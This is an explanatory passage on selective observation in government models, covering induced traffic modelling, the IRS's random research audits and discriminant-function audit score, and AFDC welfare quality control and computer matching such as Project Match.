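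The court held that nobody had shown that highways cause regional growth that would not otherwise have happened. It accepted that highways could change where people and jobs were located within the region and required planners to consider this. The judge also ordered the commission to delay some projects until it had adequate procedures. The judge consulted a neutral expert, Martin Wachs, in *Citizens for a Better Environment v. Wilson* (1991), but that decision mainly concerned emissions targets. Many of the final results favoured the commission.

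It is hard to separate the case's wider influence from the effects of the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments, which required planners nationwide to show that their transport plans would not worsen air pollution. *Urban Transportation Planning in the United States* (Weiner, 1997) lists the lawsuit and the federal Travel Model Improvement Program among the main events of the period. In 1995 a panel of 16 experts still could not say whether expanding urban highways generally improved or worsened air quality.

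Federal air quality rules now set modelling standards for larger urban areas with serious pollution. Planners there must use land use assumptions consistent with the roads they propose. The travel times they use to distribute trips must also roughly agree with those from the assignment step, so they usually have to repeat the calculation until the two match. Under Britain's official Transport Analysis Guidance, planners should let demand vary with the cost of travel unless they can show that the effect would be small.

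Planetizen's *Failing to Account for Induced Traffic, Even When the Public Demands It* (2020) reports that few traffic models feed travel times back into the number of trips, the choice of destinations or the growth of population and jobs. It recommends using elasticities from published research to improve the estimates.

California's transport department has recommended a calculator of this kind since 2020. It uses an elasticity of 1.0 for interstate highways and 0.75 for other major roads. If a metropolitan area has 1,000 lane-miles of interstate carrying 10 billion vehicle miles a year, adding ten lane-miles would induce about 100 million more vehicle miles a year. The calculator avoids the assumption that travel is fixed, but it applies an average to every project. A new lane on an empty stretch of interstate gets the same estimate as one at the region's worst bottleneck.

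## Auditing at random: how the US tax agency trained its selection model

A tax agency learns whether a return is correct only by auditing it, and in fiscal year 1986 the IRS audited about 1.1 million of 102 million individual returns. A model trained only on the returns an agency chose to audit would have no data on whether the others were correct.

Suppose past audits suggest that restaurant owners understate their tax by $2,000 on average and builders by $1,000, so the agency audits only restaurant owners. If the builders' average later rises to $4,000, no audit will record it. Even if the agency retrains its model every year on the latest results, it will keep finding that restaurant owners are the best target.

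In 2020, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, published *Individual Returns With Large Business Losses and No Income Pose Significant Compliance Risk*. The report covered 1,142 audited returns that claimed business losses of at least $100,000 and no business receipts. The average extra tax was $53,183, compared with $15,185 for audits chosen by the IRS's main score. TIGTA found another 33,176 unaudited returns with similar losses and urged the IRS to pursue them. But examiners may have picked the 1,142 because something else about them looked wrong, in which case the rest would yield much less. Auditing a few hundred of the rest at random would have shown how much they were likely to yield. The IRS declined to commit more resources to them.

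### The compliance surveys

The IRS had been auditing at random since the 1960s, through the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program. Every three or four years, it randomly selected about 50,000 returns and gave them to its best auditors (Beron, Tauchen and Witte, 1988, *A Structural Equation Model for Tax Compliance and Auditing*). The auditors asked each taxpayer to prove every line, and recorded the amount reported and the amount they believed was correct. If someone in the sample belonged to a partnership with fewer than 11 partners, they also audited the partnership and all its other partners.

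The agency used the results of its random audits to build and test its selection score, measure how much tax people reported correctly, and estimate how much different numbers of audits would bring in. The score didn't affect who entered the random sample, but it could still change how people filed. If taxpayers learned which entries attracted audits, they could alter them, which is partly why the agency kept its formulas secret. A new round of random audits would detect such a change, but only after several years.

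### From reported amounts to a score

Before the agency had computers, experienced examiners sorted returns by hand. In 1963 it programmed some of their rules into a computer, which flagged far more returns than the staff could audit. The agency then ranked returns by how many rules they triggered, but this treated every rule as equally important and independent of the others.

The agency replaced this with the discriminant function, which the statistician R. A. Fisher developed in the 1930s. It combines many measurements into one number that separates two groups as well as possible. In *The Selection of Returns for Audit by the IRS*, Hiniker described how the agency's analysts adapted the function by building a separate formula for each class of taxpayer, defined mainly by income and by whether the person had a business or a farm.

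For each class, the agency formed one group of survey returns whose audits had produced a large tax increase and another whose audits had produced little or no change. It left out returns with a medium increase because they resembled a mixture of both groups and would score in between anyway.

They then divided each line of the return into about ten ranges and compared how often the two groups fell into each range. Hiniker gave this hypothetical example for a single line.

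| Amount reported | Large-increase group | Little-or-no-change group | Likelihood ratio | Points if the weight is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $100 | 10% | 6% | 1.67 | 3.34 |
| $101 to $200 | 25% | 15% | 1.67 | 3.34 |
| $201 to $225 | 20% | 8% | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| $226 to $250 | 10% | 10% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| $251 to $300 | 20% | 25% | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| $301 to $375 | 10% | 21% | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| $376 to $450 | 4% | 10% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
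| $451 and over | 1% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.40 |

In the top row, 10 percent of the large-increase group reported $100 or less, compared with 6 percent of the other group. Dividing 10 by 6 gives a likelihood ratio of 1.67, so an entry in this range is more typical of returns that need an audit. With a weight of 2, the entry adds about 3.34 points to the score.

Even with a ratio of 1.67, most returns with this entry may not need an audit. The little-or-no-change group usually had about three times as many returns as the large-increase group, so the odds are 1.67 to 3. About 36 percent of the two groups' returns with that entry would belong to the large-increase group.

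The weights allow for overlap between lines. If two lines nearly always rise and fall together, adding both ratios in full counts the same evidence twice. Fisher's method sets the weights to

*λ* = *S*⁻¹(*m*₁ − *m*₂)

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ list the average ratio for each line in the two groups, and *S* records how much the ratios vary and how closely they move together. Take two lines that separate the groups equally well and vary by the same amount. If they are unrelated, each might get a weight of 1. If their correlation is 0.8, each gets 0.56, so together they count for little more than one line.

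Analysts dropped the least useful line, recalculated the weights, and repeated this until dropping another would have made the formula noticeably worse. That usually left 10 to 15 lines. By the late 1970s, according to Hoffman and colleagues, the agency started with about 200 lines and ended with 25 or fewer. It also had a contractor build a second formula for each class and kept whichever did better on the survey returns. Both formulas were built from those same returns, so the chosen formula probably did somewhat better on them than it would on new returns.

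Multiplying each ratio by its weight in advance produced a lookup table, like the last column above. The computer found the range for each entry, read off the points and added them up. This saved arithmetic when computers were slow, and it kept one extreme entry from dominating the score.

Most returns were plainly unpromising, and there were so many of them that they strongly influenced the first formula. Analysts therefore discarded survey returns that scored below a cutoff, usually between the 40th and 60th percentiles, and built a second formula from the rest. The second formula ranked the highest-scoring returns 10 to 15 percent more accurately. In practice the agency used only this formula, because it put the top returns in the same order as both formulas together.

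Even then, the agency was using the method to rank returns, although it had been designed to sort them into two groups. A return with a 90 percent chance of a $1,000 error looks more like a problem return than one with a 30 percent chance of a $50,000 error, even though the expected error is $900 on the first and $15,000 on the second. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) examined how predicting whether a return has an error, instead of how large the error is, affects which income groups the agency audits.

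### How well the score worked

To compare the score with its older methods, the agency took 13,000 returns from an earlier year that nobody had reviewed. The discriminant function, the computer rules, the count of rules triggered, and examiners sorting by hand each selected 10 percent of these returns to audit. Auditors then examined every return that any method had picked. Hiniker reported that the discriminant function was best at finding returns with large tax changes, but gave no figures.

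This was a fair comparison of the four methods, because all four were applied to the same returns and auditors checked every return selected. It could not reveal errors that all four missed, since nobody audited the returns that none of them selected. The random surveys could reveal those errors. The IRS used the surveys to compare the average tax change from three kinds of selection, and Hoffman and colleagues published the results.

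| Class of return | Share audited | Random selection | Score | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonbusiness, low income | 1.3% | $36 | $230 | $745 |
| Nonbusiness, medium income | 1.5% | $93 | $802 | $1,800 |
| Nonbusiness, high income | 11.7% | $2,178 | $9,460 | $15,312 |
| Business, low income | 2.0% | $230 | $940 | $3,265 |
| Business, medium income | 2.4% | $345 | $2,755 | $5,512 |
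| Business, high income | 12.6% | $1,662 | $5,781 | $10,590 |

Selecting returns by score yielded between three and nine times as much per audit as selecting them at random, and between 29 and 62 percent of what a perfect method would have yielded. No real method could have reached 100 percent, because two returns can look identical on paper and turn out very differently when the taxpayers produce their receipts.

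Sources disagree about when the agency began using the score. Hiniker dated its full use to 1971, and TIGTA also gives that year. The Statistics.com article gives 1969 but cites no agency record. Beron and colleagues modelled audits carried out in 1969 as if formulas had selected most of them, but they describe the agency's general procedure rather than what it did that year. The agency may have been testing or partly using the formulas by 1969, but 1971 is the better date for the national system.

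### Which errors count

An audit can also show that someone paid too much. The agency's stated policy was to treat such errors as seriously as underpayments, but its analysts excluded returns from the formulas if the audit had lowered the tax. Hiniker explained that these returns had no pattern of their own and that including them would blur the difference between the two groups. When analysts later scored these returns, the scores were spread across the whole range. He concluded that excluding them had not harmed people who were owed refunds.

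Lowe told Congress in 1976 that under this system a person who overstated their tax was less likely to be audited than one who understated it. This could be true even if people who overpay score like average taxpayers, because the formula would still rank them well below the people it was built to find.

Administrators eventually found the omission "politically unacceptable", in Hiniker's words. The agency began to define the groups by the size of the tax change in either direction and accepted that the formulas would be somewhat less efficient. The audits did not change, but officials now counted different results as a success and trained the model to find them.

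A similar choice affected the agency's measure of compliance, which divided the tax that people reported by the tax that the audits suggested they should have reported. For years the agency added overpayments and underpayments together as errors, and then it switched to counting only underpayments. Suppose people report $900 million, underpay by $100 million and overpay by $20 million. Under the old definition, compliance is 900/1,020, or 88 percent. Under the new one, the same returns give 900/1,000, or 90 percent.

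Keeping separate formulas for each class was also a policy decision. In the early 1970s the agency tested a single formula for all individual returns, and it mostly picked people with high incomes. Planners objected that this would require more highly trained auditors and leave everyone else almost unaudited. They kept the classes and decided separately how many audits each would get, so the score ranked taxpayers only within their class.

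### What random audits cost and what they miss

Research audits fall hardest on people who did nothing wrong and must still prove every line of their return. The agency also gives up tax it could have found elsewhere, and TIGTA's figures for fiscal years 2014 to 2018 allow a rough estimate of how much. Research audits made up 86,726 of about a million field audits of individuals and found an average of $5,952 each, compared with $15,185 for audits chosen by score. If each research audit had instead been an average score-selected one, the agency would have assessed about $160 million more a year. The true loss could be higher, because research audits take longer, or lower, because the next returns on the list would have been less promising than average.

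Hoffman and colleagues thought the surveys had one benefit for enforcement, because taxpayers who knew about them could never be sure that a low score would protect them. But with 50,000 audits among more than 70 million returns, the chance of being selected in a survey year was about 1 in 1,400, which probably worried few people.

Choosing returns at random does not help auditors find hidden income. Beron and colleagues wrote that even the survey's auditors missed a substantial share of unreported income, and were much better at catching exaggerated deductions. The missed income affects the selection score as well as the survey's statistics. If a shopkeeper hides cash sales and the auditor finds nothing, the return goes into the little-or-no-change group, which pushes the formula toward giving similar returns lower scores. More random audits of the same kind would repeat the mistake.

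*Tax Gap* (2024), a review by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the IRS adjusts its findings for evasion that auditors miss. For 2014 to 2016, the adjustment raised estimated underreporting by individuals from $145 billion a year to $278 billion. Nearly half of the higher estimate came from a statistical model, and the IRS had not analysed why auditors missed the evasion.

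The agency also built a special score for unreported income. *Predictors of Unreported Income* (Cyr, Eckhardt and colleagues, 2002) describes a test in which 11 experienced agents reviewed the same 400 returns, half with very high scores and half with low ones, without knowing which were which. When they had the full returns, a majority of the agents suspected unreported income in 122 of the 200 high-scoring returns and 40 of the 200 low-scoring ones. The score agreed fairly well with the agents' judgment, but nobody audited the returns for the test, so it could not show whether the score found income that experienced agents would miss.

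### The gap in the 1990s and the new programme

The IRS suspended the surveys in the 1990s. When Cyr and colleagues updated their formulas for the 2002 test, the newest random audits they could use covered 1988 returns. The replacement program, the National Research Program, first sampled returns for 2001. The agency had no random audits of this kind for the 12 tax years in between, while tax law, incomes and ways of earning money changed.

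Ordinary audits from those years cannot show how much the score worsened. GAO's *Tax Administration* (1999) covered 1.1 million face-to-face audits of returns received from 1992 to 1994, of which the score had selected 59 percent. Audits chosen in other ways found errors more often and led to larger recommended tax increases. But the agency's policy was to use other methods when a return looked more promising than a typical high-scoring one, so those audits should have done better even if the score was working perfectly. The agency collected an estimated 57 percent of the extra tax recommended in score-selected audits, compared with 35 percent in the others.

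The new programme began with about 45,000 returns. From 2006 the agency drew about 13,000 a year and combined three years of returns for its estimates. It cut the sample to 3,400 for 2016 and then settled on about 4,000, citing a lack of resources. It sampled some kinds of taxpayer more heavily than others and corrected for this with weights. If it chose 1 in 1,000 returns of some kind, each counted as 1,000.

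For 2019 the agency drew 4,000 returns in the traditional way and 4,000 with machine-learning models. GAO's *Tax Gap* reports that the second 4,000 contained two samples. For a sample of 1,500, a model grouped all returns by how much new information they were likely to provide, and the agency drew at random from each group. Every return had a chance of selection, so with the right weights these are still random audits. For the other 2,500, the agency picked returns that were likely to produce a large tax change, which brings selective observation back into the research programme.

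The IRS dropped the traditional sample after 2019 without waiting for the comparison. For 2021 the research programme again covered 4,000 returns, but only 1,500 came from the sample that gave every return a chance of selection. The redesigned sample has included fewer than 500 claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, compared with more than 2,500 before. To make up for the smaller numbers, the IRS is exploring ways to combine research audits with ordinary ones, which would require correcting for how it chose the ordinary ones.

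Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested ways to raise revenue and estimate total underpayment with one set of audits. They treated the randomly audited returns for 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, used different rules to choose which to "audit", and compared the results with the known answers. Always picking the returns with the highest predicted errors raised plenty of revenue but gave badly biased estimates of total underpayment. Adding even a few random picks removed most of the bias, though it was not guaranteed to do so every time.

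Researchers have developed a method that gives riskier returns a higher chance of selection and records the chance for every return. To estimate total errors, analysts divide the error found in each audit by that return's chance of selection, then add the results. Suppose 100 high-risk returns have errors of $1,000 each and 900 low-risk returns have errors of $100 each, for a true total of $190,000. The agency audits half of the high-risk returns and 1 percent of the low-risk ones, or 59 in all. Multiplying the average error found by 1,000 returns gives about $863,000. Dividing each error by its return's chance of selection gives $100,000 for the high-risk returns and $90,000 for the low-risk ones, which add up to the true total. The weakness is that each of the nine low-risk audits represents 100 returns, so a single unusual error of $5,000 would add nearly half a million dollars to the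 estimate.

### Measuring racial disparity

Researchers later used random audits to study whether the agency selected taxpayers fairly. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) analysed 148 million returns for 2014, about 780,000 audits and nearly 72,000 random audits from several years. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from names and neighbourhoods. They calculated the difference in audit rates with one method that tends to understate it and another that tends to overstate it, and checked both against North Carolina records of self-reported race. They estimated that Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

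Most of the disparity came from people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit. Among them, the agency audited Black claimants at a higher rate than other claimants at every level of error, so larger errors cannot fully explain the gap. The researchers needed random audits to make this comparison because ordinary audits show errors only for the people selected. For example, suppose the agency audits 3 percent of a group, and 20 percent of those audited owe between $2,000 and $3,000. If random audits show that 10 percent of the whole group owe that much, the audit rate for people who do is 0.20 × 3% / 0.10, or 6 percent.

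The researchers also used the random audits to simulate different selection rules for credit claimants, keeping the overall audit rate at about 1.45 percent.

| How the agency picks credit claimants | Audit rate, Black | Audit rate, non-Black |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaim of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaim of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
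| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underpayment of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The disparity reverses when the model predicts all unpaid tax instead of overclaimed credits. The largest underpayments came mostly from people who hid business income, who were disproportionately non-Black. Black claimants more often made errors about which children they could claim, which led to large overclaims of credits. Choosing audits by predicted total underpayment would also have found more money, an average of $10,164 per audit instead of $5,952, although audits of business income cost more to carry out.

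Changing the target in the simulation reversed the result, which is strong evidence that the choice of target was a major cause. It does not show that a feedback loop was at work. The agency's selection program is confidential, so the researchers used their own model, though it produced a disparity close to the real one. The results of the random audits could also be biased if auditors missed more evasion in one racial group than in the other. The researchers thought this unlikely to matter much among credit claimants, because the best-known failures of random audits involve people with very high incomes.

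### The agency's newer models

By 2025 the IRS was still using the discriminant function, which depended on the research audits, alongside newer models that were not trained on audits. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) describes models for individuals, mid-sized corporations and large partnerships. These models learn how the entries on current returns usually relate to each other and flag those that do not fit. The model for individuals suggests three issues on a return for an auditor to examine.

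A model that picks out unusual returns avoids a feedback loop through audit results, but an unusual return is not necessarily wrong. A pilot of another model, which would choose individual returns, found more tax per hour of work but also led to more audits that ended with no change. The agency had not decided whether to use that model. It had tested its models using random samples or past audits before putting them into use, but had no adequate process for checking afterwards whether they worked better than the older methods.

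TIGTA recommended using the results of completed audits to refine the models. For example, a model should stop recommending an issue that repeatedly produced no extra tax. The IRS agreed to do this if it had enough staff. The change would correct some mistakes, but it would also create the feedback loop that the compliance surveys avoided. Once the model stops recommending an issue, auditors will seldom examine it, and the agency may not notice if people start to cheat there. TIGTA also suggested learning from issues that auditors add themselves, but this would help only where auditors already have suspicions. A small number of random checks on the dropped issues would let the agency detect cheating that auditors don't suspect.

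GAO found that by August 2025 the agency had documented how the research programme's sampling models work and had a partial plan for evaluating the new samples. But officials had said in May that work on a process for validating the models was on hold because of other priorities.

The agency's use of AI has spread well beyond audit selection. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses in June 2025, although the agency's list was incomplete. Money (2026) reported in May that the IRS planned to rely more on AI and less on human auditors. The number of examiners who audit in person had already fallen by 25 to 40 percent between 2010 and 2019. Further cuts would make random audits harder to sustain, because an examiner must go through each return almost line by line.

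## Counting every kind of error: welfare reviews and computer matching

Random sampling, which the tax agency used for its research audits, does not help with mistakes that an agency leaves out of its score. In the 1970s, states closely reviewed random samples of cases in Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), then the country's largest cash welfare program, which paid about $11 billion a year to 11 million people. But the score that decided whether a state would lose federal money counted aid paid in error but not aid wrongly refused.

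### How the reviews worked

Federal officials had checked samples of welfare cases since 1952, at first only for mistakes in arithmetic. A 1970 revision required random samples and checks outside the office, and a 1973 revision added financial penalties. *Computer-Aided Techniques Against Public Assistance Fraud* (Fischel and Siegel, 1980) describes the resulting system, in which states reviewed about 45,000 active cases nationwide every six months. For each case, a reviewer read the file, interviewed the family in person and independently confirmed every fact that affected the grant. Reviewers ignored errors of less than $5 a month.

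Federal staff then repeated the review on a subsample of a sixth to a third of the completed cases, according to GAO's *Issues and Alternatives for Reforming Quality Control Systems* (1986). They also looked at every case the state had dropped, for example because the family had refused to cooperate. Otherwise, a state could have dropped its most difficult cases and reported a lower error rate.

The reviewers usually worked for the agency whose decisions they were judging, which gave them a reason to be lenient. When federal staff re-reviewed cases, they generally found somewhat more errors than the agency's reviewers had, and the government combined both sets of findings into an official error rate. The re-review therefore partly corrected for changes in how reviewers recorded errors.

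Between April 1973 and December 1976, an average of 34.3 percent of cases contained an error. In 8.1 percent the family was ineligible, in 18.6 percent it received too much and in 7.6 percent it received too little. Welfare offices caused half of the errors in the year to June 1976, mostly by failing to act.

### What counted toward the penalty

States also drew a separate sample of refused applications and closed cases, so the government had some information about mistakes in both directions. It used only part of that information to set penalties.

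| Kind of error | Sample that could reveal it | Counted toward an AFDC penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to an ineligible family | Active cases | Yes |
| Overpayment to an eligible family | Active cases | Yes |
| Underpayment to an eligible family | Active cases | No |
| Wrongful refusal or closure | Refused and closed cases | No |

Under the 1973 rules, states could lose federal money if more than 3 percent of their cases were ineligible or more than 5 percent were overpaid. Maryland sued, and in 1976 a federal court rejected those limits as arbitrary but allowed the government to set reasonable ones. Later rules limited the share of dollars misspent, and Congress lowered that limit to 3 percent from fiscal year 1984. A state that received $200 million in federal AFDC money and had a 7 percent error rate would owe the 4 percent above the limit, or $8 million.

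For fiscal year 1981, the government demanded $69.2 million from 22 states. California submitted about 59,000 pages asking for relief from a $35 million penalty.

States had good reason to dispute the figures, because samples of 300 to 2,400 cases a year gave imprecise error rates. In fiscal year 1983, when the target was 4 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval for Florida's AFDC error rate ran from 3.8 to 5.2 percent. The government used the midpoint, so Florida could have received a bill even if its true error rate met the target. Medicaid, the health program for poor people, used similar reviews, and a single error in one case raised New Mexico's 1982 rate from 1.8 to 10.8 percent.

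Larger samples would have reduced this uncertainty, but they would not have changed the incentive to count the cost of overpayments and ignore the harm of wrongful refusals.

### How closing eligible cases improves the rate

Suppose a state pays the same grant to 100,000 families, of whom 6,000 are ineligible, so its error rate is 6 percent. It starts requiring an extra document and closes the case of anyone who doesn't send it. A fifth of the ineligible families fail to respond, and so do a tenth of the eligible ones, because they missed the letter or couldn't get the document in time.

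| | Before the demand | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible families paid | 6,000 | 4,800 |
| Eligible families paid | 94,000 | 84,600 |
| Eligible families cut off | 0 | 9,400 |
| Official error rate | 6.0% | 5.4% |
| Rate if wrongful closures also counted | 6.0% | 14.4% |

The state has cut off nearly eight eligible families for every ineligible one, yet its official error rate has fallen. The rate falls whenever a demand removes a larger proportion of the ineligible families than of the eligible ones, however many eligible families it removes. It would stay the same if the demand removed equal proportions of both groups, and would rise slightly if the demand removed only eligible families.

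AFDC reviewers also counted "technical" errors, such as a file that lacked a family member's social security number or a form assigning child support payments to the state. The family might qualify in every other respect, but closing its case would remove an error from the active caseload. A state could therefore lower its error rate without finding any families with too much income.

GAO reports that counting technical errors raised the national error rate for fiscal year 1981 from 6.5 to 7.6 percent, and the number of states facing penalties from 19 to 28. Families seldom caused these errors. In mid-1982, state agencies caused 96 percent of the errors involving missing social security numbers and 99 percent of those involving missing child support forms.

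Adding wrongful closures to the score would only partly solve this problem. If an office closes a case because a document is missing, a reviewer who confirms that it is missing may well mark the closure as correct. To find the harm, the reviewer would have to contact the family and find out whether they would have qualified with the document.

States could also reduce errors by rewriting their rules so that a particular situation no longer broke them, which Fischel and Siegel list among the recognized "corrective actions." This could be sensible if the old rule was needlessly complicated, but the error rate would fall even if every family received the same payment as before. In 1977 GAO found that the federal welfare department had overstated its progress, because changes in administrative practice had reduced errors without necessarily reducing payments.

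### The evidence and the case for the controls

The political scientists Evelyn Brodkin and Michael Lipsky argued in 1983 that quality control was restricting access to welfare. Because offices risked penalties only for paying too much, they asked for more proof and became more willing to refuse or close cases when it didn't arrive. Brodkin developed the argument in *The False Promise of Administrative Reform* (1986), a close study of Massachusetts. The book is good evidence of how the incentive affected offices, but a study of one state can't show how many families lost aid nationwide.

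The only national figure comes from an interested party, the legal advocacy group NCLEJ, which says it gave the National Academy of Sciences studies showing that the one-sided policy led to one million eligible families being denied aid each year. That would equal more than a quarter of the 3.5 million families on the rolls in 1977. Probably fewer families went without help for long, since some of those refused would have reapplied successfully later.

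Officials had a serious case for the controls. In the first half of 1977, governments misspent about $440 million on ineligible and overpaid families and underpaid others by about $45 million. The federal government paid more than half the program's cost, but states ran it, and without penalties the federal government had little control over how carefully they spent its money. Missing social security numbers mattered too, because offices needed the numbers to check income. Fischel and Siegel add that many of the program's supporters wanted strict action against fraud to stop public support from falling.

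The official AFDC error rate fell from 16.5 percent in 1973 to 6.5 percent in 1983. GAO attributed part of the fall to simpler policies and new definitions of error, and thought it unclear how much the penalties had contributed. The $45 million in underpayments also leaves out families that received nothing because an office had wrongly turned them away, so comparing it with overpayments understates what families lost.

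The Food Stamp program already rewarded states for a more balanced score. To earn a bonus, a state had to keep its overpayments and underpayments together below 5 percent, and its rate of wrongful refusals and closures below the previous year's national average. Seventeen states earned $10.5 million in bonuses for fiscal year 1981 and the first half of 1982. GAO suggested extending the bonus to AFDC or combining all four kinds of error in a new measure. It listed one disadvantage as the larger caseloads and higher costs that would come with fewer wrongful refusals. However, the extra benefits would go to people who were legally entitled to them.

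GAO also considered separating the search for causes of error from the calculation of penalties. An office that expects to be penalized for each mistake has less reason to look hard for them. Congress ordered an independent study in the mid-1980s, and the National Research Council's *From Quality Control to Quality Improvement in AFDC and Medicaid* (1988) recommended a new system, drawing on advice from quality improvement experts.

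### Choosing cases with error-prone profiles

Some states also used the random reviews to build statistical profiles of cases likely to contain errors. Washington, D.C., had about 31,300 AFDC cases, and federal rules required it to recheck all of them every six months. It had enough staff to recheck only a fifth of the cases, and it chose those in alphabetical order.

GAO's *Welfare Payments Reduced* (1979) describes how the auditors and the city built three formulas to replace alphabetical order. They applied discriminant analysis, which the tax agency used for its audit score, to 2,481 cases that the city's quality control reviewers had drawn at random and checked. They estimated the weights from 833 cases and tested them on the other 1,648. They considered 74 characteristics but used only the 17 already in computer files, such as children's ages and reported earnings. Each final formula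 included seven to nine of these.

The next table shows what GAO expected reviewers to find if they checked a fifth of the caseload. The last column is the average overpayment per case after subtracting underpayments. The priority list was an earlier ranking that the city based on staff experience.

| How the city picks cases | Ineligible | Overpaid | Underpaid | Net overpayment per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
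| At random | 13% | 24% | 7% | $42 |
| Priority list | 18% | 41% | 14% | $32 |
| Formula for any overpayment | 18% | 45% | 14% | $46 |
| Formula for overpayments of $100 or more | 21% | 36% | 5% | $76 |

The priority list did worse than random selection when measured by net overpayment, even though 73 percent of its cases contained an error, compared with 44 percent of the random ones. This was partly because its cases included twice as many underpaid families, each of which reduced the net saving. A manager who wanted correct payments would have ranked the methods differently from one who wanted to save money.

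The city chose the formula for large overpayments, which was the worst of the four at finding underpaid families. GAO projected that after a year of using it, the underpaid share of the whole caseload would rise from 6.6 to 7.2 percent, while the ineligible share would fall from 13.4 to 11.3 percent.

The formula did better in use than this projection suggests. In the first ten months, starting in May 1977, staff reviewed 8,576 cases and found errors in 4,427. About 8.6 percent of the cases were underpaid, while GAO had expected only 3 percent. The average net overpayment was $53.49, close to the predicted $54.98 and above the $39 that quality control reviewers had found in a random sample earlier that year. These ten months were a stronger test than GAO's predictions, which came from applying the formula to the caseload of late 1975, the same period as the cases used to set the weights.

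GAO advised the city to update the formula with new quality control cases. Reviewers drew those cases at random, so the updates would avoid selective observation, but they could not correct the choice of target, which the officials had made.

Other places had mixed results. Cases chosen using South Carolina's profile were twice as likely to contain errors as cases chosen at random. Texas found a similar advantage but abandoned its profiles, partly because it lacked the computers to use them statewide and partly because caseworkers felt the method left no room for their judgment.

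### Project Match

Agencies use computer matching to find families whose records disagree with another file. It became prominent in 1977, when the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) began Project Match, which compared state welfare rolls with lists of federal employees. Some federal workers earned little enough to qualify for aid, so appearing on both lists did not prove wrongdoing.

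The early results looked promising. A pilot covering 6,000 HEW employees in Washington produced 216 hits, according to Time magazine. More than half of the hits involved an error, with 77 people found ineligible and 39 overpaid.

The larger comparison covered 26 states, which had about three-quarters of the country's AFDC recipients and about three-quarters of its federal employees. A computer looked for Social Security numbers that appeared in both the AFDC and federal employee files. The employing agencies then checked each person's job and pay, and HEW discarded hits that were invalid, involved small sums or concerned people who had left their jobs. State welfare offices compared the rest with their case files. Fischel and Siegel give the counts after one year of state reviews.

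| Stage | Cases | Share of raw hits |
|---|---|---|
| Social security number in both files | 33,000 | 100% |
| Sent to states after checks with employers | 18,900 | 57% |
| Reviewed by states | 14,352 | 43% |
| Found to contain an error | 4,710 | 14% |
| Under investigation for fraud | 1,000 | 3% |
| Prosecuted | 96 | 0.3% |

The states had not yet reviewed about 4,500 of the cases they received. If those contained errors at the same rate as the reviewed cases, the total with errors would have reached about 6,200, or 19 percent of the raw hits. Even after the checks with employers, two-thirds of the cases the states reviewed contained no error.

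The number of prosecutions is too narrow a measure of fraud. HEW's criteria required a person to be wholly ineligible, to have been overpaid by more than $2,000 in a year and to earn more than $10,000. Many prosecutors also gave welfare cases low priority. The count of 4,710 errors is too broad a measure, because it included honest mistakes and failures by the welfare office.

Ohio had a similar experience when it compared its welfare rolls with federal earnings records in 1978. It got about 54,000 raw hits and examined 34,000 in the first year. Of those, 13,000 were false matches or involved work at a time when the family was not on welfare. Another 17,000 were genuine matches with no error in the grant, usually a sign that the office already had the right information. That left 4,000 errors, or 12 percent of the hits examined, and investigators found no intent to defraud in 2,400 of them.

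### How a hit becomes a recorded error

Many false hits had ordinary causes. Ohio compared its January 1978 list of recipients with earnings from the first half of 1977, so a mother who lost her job in the summer and then applied for aid could appear to be hiding wages. A clerk could swap two digits of a social security number and attach a stranger's salary to a family's file. Some offices entered a mother's number for all her children. In New York City, a match with bank records found 8,000 recipients with assets, but many seemed to have reported them properly or to own too little to affect their aid.

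A hit is therefore a reason to check a case, but Fischel and Siegel found that local offices were short of staff to do the checking. An overworked office could send the family a letter asking about the wages, then close the case if it got no answer. The file would show a match followed by a closure. Anyone who later counted such closures as errors found by matching would include families whose wages nobody had confirmed.

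Those counts could justify more matching. After a match with federal earnings records, New York City had stopped aid in 1,578 cases and projected savings of $9.6 million. Some agencies counted as savings the grants a family would have received over the usual length of a case, but left out the cost of the staff who sorted through the hits. By that method, wrongly cutting off an eligible family counts as a saving. If the agency also trains a profile on closed cases, the profile will pick out families who don't answer letters.

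An agency can prevent this by separately recording the raw hit, what the employer or bank confirmed, what the family said, and the reason for the decision. It would then count "closed, wages confirmed" as a confirmed error without also counting "closed, no reply".

Matching also shifts attention toward the errors it can detect. It works best when people use their real social security numbers, so it more easily finds a cleaner who failed to report a part-time job than someone who claims aid under several false identities. Investigators complained that this drew them into many minor cases. An agency that judged fraud by its matches would conclude that most of it was small and unsophisticated.

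### Verification, notice and appeal

Families already had some protection against decisions based on weak evidence. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their benefits. The state must give them timely notice and its reasons, and let them speak in person and question the witnesses against them. An impartial official must then decide the case based on the evidence presented at the hearing. If a family contests a computer match, the office therefore needs more evidence than a printout showing the family's number.

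Congress made matching routine in 1984, when it required states to compare the income of AFDC, Medicaid and Food Stamp recipients with federal records. Critics doubted that the savings from matching exceeded its full cost, and GAO noted that no rule formally required agencies to compare the two. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 was meant to increase administrative control and oversight, Ortiz explains in *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection*.

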